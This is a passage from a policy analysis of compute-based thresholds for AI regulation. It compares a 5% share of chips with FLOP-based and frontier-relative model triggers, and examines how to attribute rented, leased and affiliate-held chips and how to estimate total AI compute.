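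3. Choose the size of each year's largest training run, which takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute.
4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90%, and models in the next factor of ten get about 9%. Then draw models at random from each size range until its compute runs out.

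They ran this simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

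The first two rows add up all models released so far, while the last row counts only one year's releases, so the table exaggerates the contrast. Subtracting each median from the next gives roughly 32 new models above 10²⁵ in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. A regulator using the EU's threshold would still face about three times as many new models in 2028 as one using the frontier-relative threshold, and the difference grows every year.

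The number in the last row stays steady largely because of the method. If a year's training compute doubles, the largest run doubles too, the size range just below it moves up by the same factor, and the same number of models fits inside. That number depends on the largest run's share of the year's training compute. In Kumar and Manning's example, about 56 models can fit within a factor of ten of the largest run if that run takes 5% of the total, but only about five can if it takes half.

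The historical record gives some independent support. For 2020 to 2023, the database has 7, 19, 16 and 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run. These counts vary but show no clear rise, while the total above 10²³ FLOP rose from 2 to 54 over the same years. Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals contain all of these counts, but they built their model using the same years, so this is a weak test of how well it predicts.

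Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used the same database but a different method. Its median projection was about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its results for frontier-relative thresholds were less reassuring. In the median scenario, 11 new models a year would use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute by 2030, but the projection was 3 if only one or two developers kept investing and 56 if many did. Unlike a 5% share threshold, which can cover at most 19 companies, a frontier-relative threshold has no fixed limit.

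### Actual counts so far

Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries and stops around the middle of 2025. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch could not rule them out. Epoch's later table of model scores, which runs to June 2026, adds estimates above 10²⁵ for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max, all from the second half of 2025. If each counts as a separate model, the total is 36, within the forecast range of 32 to 64 for the end of 2025. Three models (Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) have estimates above 10²⁶, which is the bottom of the forecast range of 3 to 11 models.

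These are minimum counts. Nearly all the closed frontier models released in 2026 have no published compute estimate, so nobody outside the companies can check the forecasts for this year. The missing estimates are also a problem for frontier-relative thresholds, because a regulator cannot calculate a tenth of the largest run without knowing its size. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could reset the threshold every three months based on the largest model at the time. For this to work, developers would have to report their training compute confidentially.

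The published estimates also show how much a frontier-relative threshold can depend on one company. The highest is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, from the developer now called SpaceXAI. A threshold set at one tenth of that would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, would be just above it at an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵. If any developer then trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would double to 10²⁶, and a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-5 would fall below it without being any safer.

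Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla assess this kind of rule in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. They think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, about as many as Kumar and Manning's frontier-relative threshold would select each year. But they prefer continuous assessment by an expert regulator to an automatic formula, because a formula makes planning harder for developers, gives leading companies a reason to time their disclosures to move the threshold, and ignores improvements in training methods. They recommend that the EU immediately raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and then review it twice a year.

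This evidence directly supports frontier-relative thresholds for models if the aim is to keep the number of cases manageable. It applies to company shares only by analogy, because one company can release five large models or none, and its share depends on all its chips, including those that serve customers. Under both kinds of threshold, industry-wide growth does not push more and more models or companies over the threshold. For company shares, this follows from arithmetic and does not depend on a forecast.

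Kumar and Manning add that, in both cases, whether a relative threshold is better than a fixed one depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute behind it or from its position relative to the frontier. Two calculations show what a share threshold misses if the absolute amount matters.

### A company that grows more slowly than the total

A company's share changes according to a simple rule:

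new share = old share × (company's growth factor ÷ total's growth factor)

Suppose a company has 1.2 million H100-equivalents out of a total of 20 million, or 6%. Over the next year, it doubles its compute to 2.4 million while the total triples to 60 million, so its share falls to 4%. The company is now below the 5% threshold and no longer has the extra duties, even though it has twice as much compute as when they applied.

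To stay above 5%, the company would have had to grow at least 2.5-fold. If it had bought nothing, it would have dropped below the threshold after about two months.

The example's starting figures are realistic. Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly 6% of the chips sold by then. Anthropic's own share is unlikely to fall as in the example, because its compute has been growing faster than the industry's. If its compute quadrupled while the total tripled, its share would rise to 8%. The companies most likely to fall below a share threshold are large developers that keep expanding, but more slowly than the leaders.

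The company's exit is correct under the power argument for the law, because a company with 4% of compute has less leverage over customers and competitors than it had with 6%. But the exit looks like a mistake under the danger argument, since the company can still train or run every model it could before.

A defender could reply that the same capacity becomes less dangerous over time. Erben and colleagues note that society adapts to AI, partly because other AI models help to defend against misuse, and they count this as a reason to raise thresholds. Another reason to raise them is that a regulator can assess only a limited number of models. Better algorithms are a reason to lower them, because they let a developer reach the same capabilities with less compute. A share threshold strikes the right balance only if the compute a company can safely hold without extra oversight grows exactly as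 fast as the world's total. Nobody has shown that it does, and it would be a coincidence if it did.

Algorithms have improved quickly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, scores 149.7 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, and GPT-5, released eight months earlier, scores 150.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventh of GPT-5's training compute and slightly below the EU threshold. The ratio is rough because GPT-5's figure is speculative and the models come from different developers. But it suggests that a given number of chips can do considerably more each year. Under a share threshold, a company can also have more chips each year before the extra duties apply.

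### A developer with a small share and a large model

The second calculation is about developers that never come near 5%, such as one that runs 32,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic:

32,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

Those chips were at most 0.2% of the world total at the end of 2025, and the share shrinks as the total grows. Training at lower numerical precision reduces the share further because it takes fewer chips. Epoch AI converts between chips using the H100's specification of 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. By that specification, a developer that trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization would need about 16,000 chips.

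| World total (H100-equivalents) | 5% threshold | Share needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million (running, end of 2025) | 800,000 | 0.20% |
| 20 million (sold, end of 2025) | 1 million | 0.16% |
| 60 million (if the total sold triples in 2026) | 3 million | 0.05% |

This calculation covers only the final training run, and developers also need compute for experiments. Final runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. At that ratio, a developer that trained one 10²⁶ FLOP model a year would need about 10²⁷ FLOP for all its research. That would take about 80,000 H100s running all year, or 0.4% of 20 million. A larger training run would also take a small share. Matching Grok 4's estimated training compute in 90 days would take 160,000 H100s, or 0.8%.

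A 5% threshold would therefore miss any developer with little more than the chips needed to train such models. The 20 million would in principle be enough for 625 separate clusters of 32,000 H100s, and an owner of just one would be below the threshold. Far fewer organizations have the skill and the money, since renting such a cluster for 90 days costs about $170 million at $2.50 per chip-hour, but a well-funded startup can raise that much.

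This developer was never covered, unlike the company that fell from 6% to 4%, so rules about when coverage ends cannot help. Lowering the share threshold would not help much either. A threshold low enough to cover a company with 0.16% would no longer keep the number of covered companies small, which is what made a share attractive.

### American compute, global compute, or both

A law could compare a company's chips in the United States with the national total, compare its chips worldwide with the global total, or combine the two tests. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns chips but not which country they are in, so the following example, which uses four invented companies, assumes that 12 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents are in the United States. A 5% threshold would then be 600,000 H100-equivalents in the United States or 1 million worldwide.

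| Company | Chips in the US | Chips worldwide | US share | Global share | Over 5% of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 million | 1.3 million | 10.8% | 6.5% | Both totals |
| B | 800,000 | 800,000 | 6.7% | 4.0% | US total only |
| C | 400,000 | 1.2 million | 3.3% | 6.0% | Global total only |
| D | 500,000 | 500,000 | 4.2% | 2.5% | Neither |

The American test covers A and B, and the global test covers A and C. A law that applied to companies over *either* threshold would cover A, B and C, and one that required *both* would cover only A.

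For a company with all its chips in the United States, the American test is always stricter, because the national total is smaller than the world's. The choice could matter for SpaceXAI, whose largest data centers are in Memphis. At the end of 2025 it had about 615,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.1% of the world total. If all of them were in the United States, they would be 5.1% of the assumed national total of 12 million. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the company is 551,000 to 700,000, or 4.6% to 5.8% of that total, so even if the national total were known exactly, nobody could be sure which side of the threshold the company was on.

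A global test also makes coverage in the United States depend on construction abroad. Suppose the number of chips outside the country doubles from 8 million to 16 million while nothing changes at home. The world total rises to 28 million and the threshold to 1.4 million. Company A's share drops to 4.6%, so the global test no longer covers it, although it has the same chips as before. Its American share is still 10.8%. But a company can lower its American share by putting its next data center in another country, as C has done.

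An "either" test closes both gaps but raises the maximum number of companies that could be covered from 19 to 27. With these totals, 19 companies could each hold slightly more than 600,000 chips in the United States, and the roughly 8.6 million chips left in the world would be enough for eight more companies with just over 1 million each. A "both" test keeps the maximum at 19, but it no longer covers a company if either share falls below its threshold. If the aim is to avoid missing dangerous developers, "either" is the better choice. "Both" makes sense only for duties so expensive that the legislature wants to be certain a company is very large.

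In a small country, a company can hold a large share of national compute without having much compute. If the country has 20,000 H100-equivalents, a company passes 5% with just over 1,000 of them. A law there could cover only companies that have both a 5% share and a minimum amount of compute.

### Four possible repairs

Legislators could keep the 5% threshold and add a rule to deal with its faults. The table shows how four such rules would apply to the company whose share fell from 6% to 4%, the developer with 32,000 H100s and a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company that owns 10% of all chips but has no frontier model.

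| Rule | Fell from 6% to 4% | 32,000 H100s | Owns 10%, no frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% alone | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Enter above 5%, leave below 3% | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 5%, with coverage for at least two years | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 5% or 1 million H100-equivalents | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 5% and a frontier model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

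**A lower exit line** would start coverage above 5% and end it only below 3%, so that a company near the threshold does not move in and out of the law with every new estimate. This is useful when estimates are as uncertain as those for SpaceXAI. For the company that fell to 4%, however, the rule only delays its exit. If its compute doubles again while the total triples again, its share falls to 2.7% and it is no longer covered, despite having four times its original compute. The rule also treats companies with the same share differently, since one that has grown from 2% to 4% has no extra duties while one that has shrunk from 6% to 4% does. Because a covered company may hold as little as 3%, the theoretical maximum number of covered companies rises from 19 to 33.

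**A minimum period of coverage.** A law could keep a company covered for two years after its share was last above 5%. Auditors could then finish their work, and the company could not drop its duties partway through a risky project. But a company that had really become smaller, for example by selling most of its chips and ending its frontier development, would keep paying for audits with little purpose unless the regulator could release it early. The company in the example would again leave coverage with about four times its original compute.

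A related measure is to set minimum periods between adjustments to the threshold, as Erben and colleagues suggest. They note that training runs typically take two to six months. If the total triples in a year, a threshold that follows it continuously rises by more than 70% in six months, so a developer could be above it when a run begins and below it when the run ends. Publishing one number each January would make planning easier. But by December, a number set at 5% of the total would equal only 1.7% of the new total, and the law could cover a company with a third of the intended share. With quarterly updates, the threshold would fall only to about 3.8% of the total before each correction.

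A law could cover any company that holds either 5% of the total or 1 million H100-equivalents. This would still cover the company that fell to 4%, since its 2.4 million chips exceed the fixed amount however fast others grow. But an "or" test always applies the lower of its two thresholds. Once the total passes 20 million, 5% is more than 1 million, so the share no longer affects which companies are covered. With a total of 60 million, up to 59 companies could be above the fixed amount. A higher fixed amount only postpones this. At 3 million, it would miss the company with 2.4 million, and the share would become irrelevant once the total passed 60 million, perhaps within a year. In a growing industry, this test is in effect a fixed threshold, and a legislature could set one directly without having to estimate the total.

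Requiring both a share of compute and a frontier model would spare a company that rents out its chips or uses them to rank advertisements. Existing proposals already combine tests in this way. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, describes an Arizona bill that applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million in compute costs, and also to models distilled from them. The two lawyers warn that a vague test with many parts would discourage innovation. A share and a FLOP count are both numbers, so a test combining them would at least be clear on paper.

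But an "and" test can only remove companies from the law, so it can't bring in the company that fell to 4% or the developer with 32,000 H100s. It also brings back the disputes about which operations count as training. A fixed model test of 10²⁶ FLOP would exclude fewer chip owners as runs of that size become cheaper. A test set relative to the largest training run would stay selective for longer, provided the regulator knew the size of that run.

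None of the four repairs covers the developer with 32,000 H100s. To cover it, a law needs a separate trigger that applies to models regardless of their developer's share. A frontier-relative trigger would cover the developer's 10²⁶ model only until someone trained a model with more than ten times as much compute. After that, only a fixed threshold would still cover new 10²⁶ models, and the regulator would have to handle a growing number of models above it.

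## Whose compute counts: owners, tenants and affiliates

The number of chips a leading developer holds, which the calculations so far have taken as given, depends on whether rented chips count. According to Epoch AI, other companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. If a law counted only the chips a company owned, a 5% threshold would miss both developers however many chips they rented.

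### Four attribution rules

A legislature could choose among at least four rules for deciding which company a chip counts for:

- The owner rule counts a chip for the company that has legal title to it.
- The operator rule counts it for the company that runs the data center.
- The tenant rule counts it for the company with the right to use its capacity, usually because that company pays for it. An owner that keeps a chip for its own work is its own tenant.
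- The control rule counts it for whichever company can decide what runs on it.

The table applies these rules to six current arrangements.

| Chips | Owner | Operator | Tenant | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas | Oracle | Oracle or the company running the site | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic | Anthropic |
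| Amazon chips running Claude for Amazon's cloud customers | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic | Probably Amazon |
| Google chips that choose advertisements | Google | Google | Google | Google |
| Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis | SpaceX | SpaceX | Anthropic | Anthropic, until the contract ends |
| Google-designed chips that a financing company leases to Anthropic | The financing company | Depends on the site | Anthropic | Anthropic |

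The operator rule is the least useful of the four, because running a data center can mean keeping the building powered and cooled or managing the servers inside it. Different companies may do these jobs, and neither necessarily decides what the chips are used for. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes a strategy called Anthropic Direct, in which other companies provide the real estate, power and data center operations while Anthropic leases the compute. Under an operator rule, those chips would count toward a contractor's share.

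### OpenAI and Anthropic as tenants

The Abilene campus shows how much an owner rule can miss. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site. Neither OpenAI, the customer for whom Oracle runs it, nor the Stargate joint venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 has a known ownership stake. The joint venture appeared to be largely defunct by early 2026.

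OpenAI has promised its suppliers more than $730 billion, including about $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft and $138 billion to Amazon, according to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), an article on a German investor site. But many of these sums are upper limits, and the Oracle contract doesn't begin until 2027. A law should therefore count the chips a company can use on a given date rather than the value of its contracts.

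Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon are likewise evidence of a long relationship, but they do not identify particular chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. The compute at the Indiana campus is easier to assign to Anthropic. Epoch estimates that Amazon had installed about 470,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, and that Anthropic was the only user or by far the largest.

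The firm that pays for a chip can also be different from the firm that controls it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for their own cloud customers. Anthropic pays for that compute and books all the revenue, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute was roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. Microsoft offered OpenAI's models in much the same way, but OpenAI did not pay for the compute and, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue. The compute Microsoft used for this may have been up to a quarter as large as the fleet OpenAI used directly.

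A tenant rule based on payment would count the chips running hosted models toward Anthropic's total but not OpenAI's, although the chips were doing the same kind of work. The control rule would treat both developers alike, counting chips toward the cloud company's total if the developer cannot move them to its own research.

The American accounting standard for leases, ASC 842, contains a test close to the control rule. A customer controls an asset if it receives substantially all the economic benefits of using it and can direct how and for what purpose it is used. An AI law could borrow that wording, but the standard covers only specific, identifiable assets. If a cloud provider is free to replace one chip with another, the contract is often for a service and not a lease. Anthropic had about $265.6 billion in minimum purchase commitments in mid-2026, excluding equipment leases, according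 to Tom's Hardware. A law that adopted the accounting definition unchanged could miss much of the capacity behind those commitments.

### Google and SpaceX as landlords

Google owns chips, trains frontier models on some of them and rents others to competing developers. In Epoch's median estimates, Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which 3.4 million were running. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, used about 1.6 million of these, with a 90% interval of 1.0 million to 2.5 million.

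The control rule gives a number between the lab's use and the company's total. The chips Google uses to choose advertisements should count, because Google could reassign them to its AI lab. On Epoch's median figures, about 1.1 million of the running chips served cloud customers for work that didn't involve DeepMind's models. If those customers controlled all of them, Google controlled the remaining 2.3 million. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because some of the 1.1 million ran other developers' models on Google's platform, and Google may have kept control of those chips.

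SpaceX, which acquired the developer xAI and renamed it SpaceXAI, now also rents compute to other companies. By mid-2026 its Colossus data centers held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic had rented all of Colossus 1, about 280,000, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch estimates that this left SpaceXAI with around 1.1 million. Google, which itself rents compute to Anthropic, then agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October, probably equivalent to another 280,000 H100s.

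According to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), the company can use its compute for its own models, such as Grok 5, while selling part of it to others. Either side can cancel the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could regain control of the rented chips quickly. The simplest solution is to count the chips as Anthropic's until the contract ends and require SpaceX to tell the regulator as soon as either side gives notice. The regulator would then have about three months to prepare for SpaceX's larger holding.

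### Joint ventures and short rentals

A law could divide a joint venture's chips among its owners in proportion to their stakes. Suppose a developer owns 30% of a venture and uses all 500,000 of its chips. A proportional owner rule would count 150,000 chips for the developer, while the control rule would count all 500,000. An investor that owned the other 70% but had no say over the work would have none under the control rule. Epoch similarly simplifies by assigning all of Colossus 2 to xAI, which owned the site jointly with outside investors.

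OpenAI's relationship with SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is harder to classify. In January 2026 OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* reports that SB Energy will build and own a campus in Milam County, Texas, while OpenAI controls the design, including how the chips are grouped and connected. Neither a minority investment nor control of the design gives a company the right to choose what runs on the finished machines, but a lease might. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed such a lease in August. A regulator would learn more from the terms of that lease than from the size of OpenAI's investment.

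Developers also rent chips for short periods. Anthropic, for example, does so when demand exceeds its capacity, usually at a higher price per unit. A law might exempt such rentals to reduce paperwork, but 90 days is long enough to train a frontier model.

Whether a company is covered also depends on the period over which the regulator averages its chips. Suppose the threshold is 1 million H100-equivalents and a developer rents 2 million for 90 days, then nothing for the rest of the year. Its yearly average is only about 493,000, so it is not covered. If the law instead used the highest average over any 90 consecutive days, the developer's average would be 2 million and it would be covered. Under that rule, a company that rented 2 million chips for only one week would average about 156,000 and would not be covered.

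### Counting a chip twice

A law that covered every chip a company "owns, operates or leases" would count many chips more than once. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialize in AI, and then rents it to its own customers. The same chip could count for the neocloud, Microsoft and the customer. If the law counted every chip three times, up to 59 companies could each exceed a 5% share, compared with 39 if it counted every chip twice.

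Analysts who add up contracts face the same problem. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) excludes $201 billion of data center leases from its total for compute contracts because tenants often resell leased capacity as cloud compute, so including the leases could count the same money twice.

A compute law could count each chip only once by following it down the chain of contracts and assigning it to the last company that can decide what runs on it. Every company higher in the chain would subtract the chip from its own total. Chips that nobody has rented would count toward their owner's total.

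A regulator concerned about market power as well as dangerous models could still track owners, but it would need separate lists of owners and users, each with its own threshold. Using the mid-2026 figures, SpaceX would have 1.4 million chips on the owner list and about 1.1 million on the user list. Each list would count a chip once, and the regulator would never add the two totals together.

### Corporate groups and minority stakes

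A company that trains models may own no chips because its parent or a sister company owns them. Existing frontier AI laws address a similar problem with revenue by adding a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates. California's SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person that controls, is controlled by or is under common control with another, directly or through intermediaries. A compute law that used the same definition would combine SpaceXAI's compute with the rest of SpaceX's, and Google DeepMind's with the rest of Google's.

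It would probably not combine Anthropic with its main suppliers. Amazon has an economic stake of about 9% in Anthropic and Google has at least 6.6%, according to Bloomberg calculations reported by Hindustan Times. Agreements limit Amazon's stake to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own limit. Amazon also holds notes that could convert into another 11%. Even a large economic stake may carry little power, since $8.0 billion of Amazon's earlier investment is converting into nonvoting shares, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

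SB 53 doesn't set the percentage at which a stake counts as control. A very low threshold for compute would have strange results. If a 5% stake made two companies affiliates, Anthropic's count would include every chip at Amazon and Google. Amazon's count would include Anthropic's chips and, if the law also counted affiliates of affiliates, those of Google, its competitor. A better rule would ignore minority stakes unless they came with rights over the developer's decisions, such as a veto over its budget or a say in how it uses its compute.

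The US Federal Trade Commission's January 2025 staff report covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and revenue-sharing rights, along with certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The staff did not conclude that the cloud companies controlled the developers, but a regulator could ask to see the same kinds of contract terms when deciding whether to treat two companies as one.

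Exclusive supply contracts need separate treatment because they can bind either the supplier or the customer. If one customer has the right to all the compute at a site, those chips should count toward the customer's share even if it owns no part of the supplier. A developer's promise to buy from only one supplier gives that supplier leverage, but not necessarily any say over what runs on the chips.

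Press releases are a poor substitute for contract terms. In a 2026 announcement about Google and Broadcom, Anthropic called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner, but its minimum commitment to Google is larger than the one to Amazon and covers a shorter period.

### Structures that lower a company's count

For financial reasons, companies already use arrangements, such as leasing, that would reduce their holdings under an owner rule. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected Anthropic to buy roughly 600,000 of Google's AI chips that year, about a gigawatt's worth. Each has about 2.3 times the capacity of an H100, so Anthropic would have owned about 1.4 million H100-equivalents from the purchase. By October, Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing described five-year leases with Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, for about $161.2 billion in rent.

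Part of this financing runs through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold assets and debt. It bought Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to capefearadvisors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* adds that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged the deal, reportedly to keep the debt off the balance sheet. Under an owner rule, all of these chips would count toward the vehicle's total and none toward Anthropic's, so the vehicle might exceed the threshold even though it trains no models.

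A developer could get a similar result from a spin-off. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI executives discussed turning Stargate into a separate company that would build data centers and lease them back to OpenAI. They abandoned the idea, but under an owner rule it could have kept the chips off OpenAI's count permanently. An affiliate rule would count the new company's chips toward OpenAI's total only while the two remained under common control. If many unrelated investors bought the company, the chips would drop out of that total even if OpenAI kept leasing them. The control rule would count the chips for OpenAI before and after such a sale.

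Splitting the developer is harder to detect. Suppose a company with 8% of all compute divides into two companies with 4% each. If the same people control both, an affiliate rule adds the shares together. If the owners differ but the companies share unreleased models and plan their training runs jointly, a regulator would need the power to treat them as one developer. A law could presume that they are one developer for two or three years after a split and let them present evidence that they operate separately.

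An American developer might also place its chips in a Canadian subsidiary and use them over the internet. The affiliate definition would count those chips toward the developer's worldwide total but not its American one, which is another reason to cover companies that exceed either threshold.

Legislators often add a general rule against avoidance. In the United States, companies must notify the government before large mergers. The regulations disregard any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding" this duty, and regulators look at the substance of the deal instead. A compute law could use the same language, but that language would not cover most of the arrangements above. Anthropic's leases have an obvious commercial purpose, and no compute-share law exists for them to avoid. A rule based on who controls the chips works better because the regulator does not need to prove why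 the parties chose their structure.

The control rule can be manipulated too. A developer might leave its landlord the formal right to decide what the cluster runs, but still tell the landlord what to run. A law could address this by giving actual use more weight than the wording of the contract. It could presume that any company using more than half of a cluster's capacity for 90 days controls all the capacity it uses there, unless the company proves otherwise.

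### What cloud providers know and could report

A regulator could obtain much of this information from cloud providers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed identity checks like those banks run on their clients. Providers would verify who was renting large amounts of compute, keep records and report customers that matched high-risk profiles set by the government. They could also suspend a customer's access at any time, which is easier than recalling exported chips.

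Their proposal relied on information that providers already collect. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, which is one chip in use for one hour. Providers can convert chip-hours into training compute, but the calculation for a compute share is simpler:

average number of chips = chip-hours billed ÷ hours in the period

A customer billed for 216 million chip-hours over 90 days (2,160 hours) had an average of 100,000 chips. The provider would then convert that number into H100-equivalents, without needing to know how efficiently the customer used the chips or whether the work was training. If a customer pays for reserved chips and leaves some idle, the provider should report the number reserved, because the customer could start using the idle chips at once.

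*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea further by describing four roles for providers: protecting models against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do and cutting off those that break the rules. It concluded that providers could probably use billing records and basic technical data to distinguish large training runs from other work and measure the compute involved. They would need access to a customer's code and data to confirm what data it trained on or whether it had run a particular safety test. A share threshold needs only the less intrusive billing and technical data.

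Both papers also considered companies that own the chips they use. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might have to keep records of their internal use, and Heim and colleagues argued that an AI company should not escape the rules by classifying its use as internal. A compute-share law would need to cover internal use. Otherwise, the companies that rent chips to Anthropic would report those chips, while Google and SpaceX would report nothing about the chips they own and use themselves.

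No single provider sees all of a large developer's compute. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, among others, so a regulator would have to combine their reports under one customer identity. Each report would also have to show whether the customer resells the capacity, so that the regulator doesn't count it twice. Egan and Heim wanted providers to work together to prevent evasion, and asked the government to explain what antitrust law lets providers share. It would be safer for providers to report only to the regulator, since several of them compete with the developers they supply.

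The US government began to adopt part of this scheme and then stopped. In January 2024, under President Biden's 2023 executive order, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identities of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. In September 2024 it proposed quarterly reports from American companies that trained very large models or acquired large computing clusters. Neither rule was final when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so they kept part of their legal basis.

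California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have similarly required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model. SB 53, which replaced it, places its safety and reporting duties on developers.

Without mandatory reports, the best public evidence about who controls rented chips comes from documents written for investors. Anthropic's filing describes how long its main contracts last and the conditions for ending them. OpenAI has published no such filing, and AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts. A regulator applying the control rule today could use public documents to determine who controls much of Anthropic's capacity, but for OpenAI it would need the legal power to demand the contracts.

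## Measuring total AI compute in the United States and the world

Billing records can show how many chips a company controls, but calculating its share also requires the total for the country or the world. No government appears to publish either total. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, which bases them mainly on chip sales.

### From chip sales to a total

Adding up the compute in known data centers is more direct than using chip sales, but it misses most of the total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that they held only 10–20% of all AI supercomputer capacity. Sales records are more complete because Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the large majority of AI chips, and the chips they sell are counted even if nobody knows where they are.

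Building a total from sales takes four steps:

1. Estimate how many chips of each type the designers have shipped.
2. Convert every type to a common unit.
3. Remove the chips that have gone out of service.
4. Assign the remaining chips to countries.

Chip designers rarely disclose how many units they ship, so the Epoch researchers Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, estimate shipments from revenue. For Nvidia, they divide quarterly AI hardware revenue among chip models using the company's comments to investors, then divide each model's revenue by its estimated price. The results depend heavily on that price. Their model gives about $126 billion in revenue outside China for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That is 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the figure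 at 4 million chips, for $100 billion.

The methods for other designers are less direct. Google buys its chips, called TPUs, through Broadcom, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides Google's estimated spending by an estimated price per chip, based on manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it starts from two campuses with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips and estimates that these are roughly half of all Trainium2 chips in use. It describes the Amazon estimates as the least certain and the Nvidia ones as the most certain. Most of its 90% ranges for chip sales run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central figure.

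Even official disclosures can mislead. Huang also announced that Nvidia had shipped 6 million GPUs of its next generation, Blackwell, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. The usual count would be 3 million, so a regulator who missed the difference would have doubled Blackwell's contribution to the total. Epoch's revenue model gives 2.54 million, which is about 15% too low.

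The mix of chip models can affect an estimate of total compute more than the number of chips does. In January 2026 Epoch revised its assumptions about how quickly Google had moved to newer TPUs. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5%, but their estimated compute rose by 36%.

Epoch does not subtract retired chips from its total. This makes little difference now, because most of the total comes from recent sales. If the total triples every year, chips sold more than three years ago make up 1/27 of it, or about 4%. If growth slowed to 50% a year, they would make up about 30%, and a regulator would need to know how many still worked.

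Assigning chips to countries is the least developed step. Chip designers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler in a different country from the final buyer. Sales records therefore give much better estimates of the world total than of national totals.

### The choice of unit

The formula for H100-equivalents is:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)

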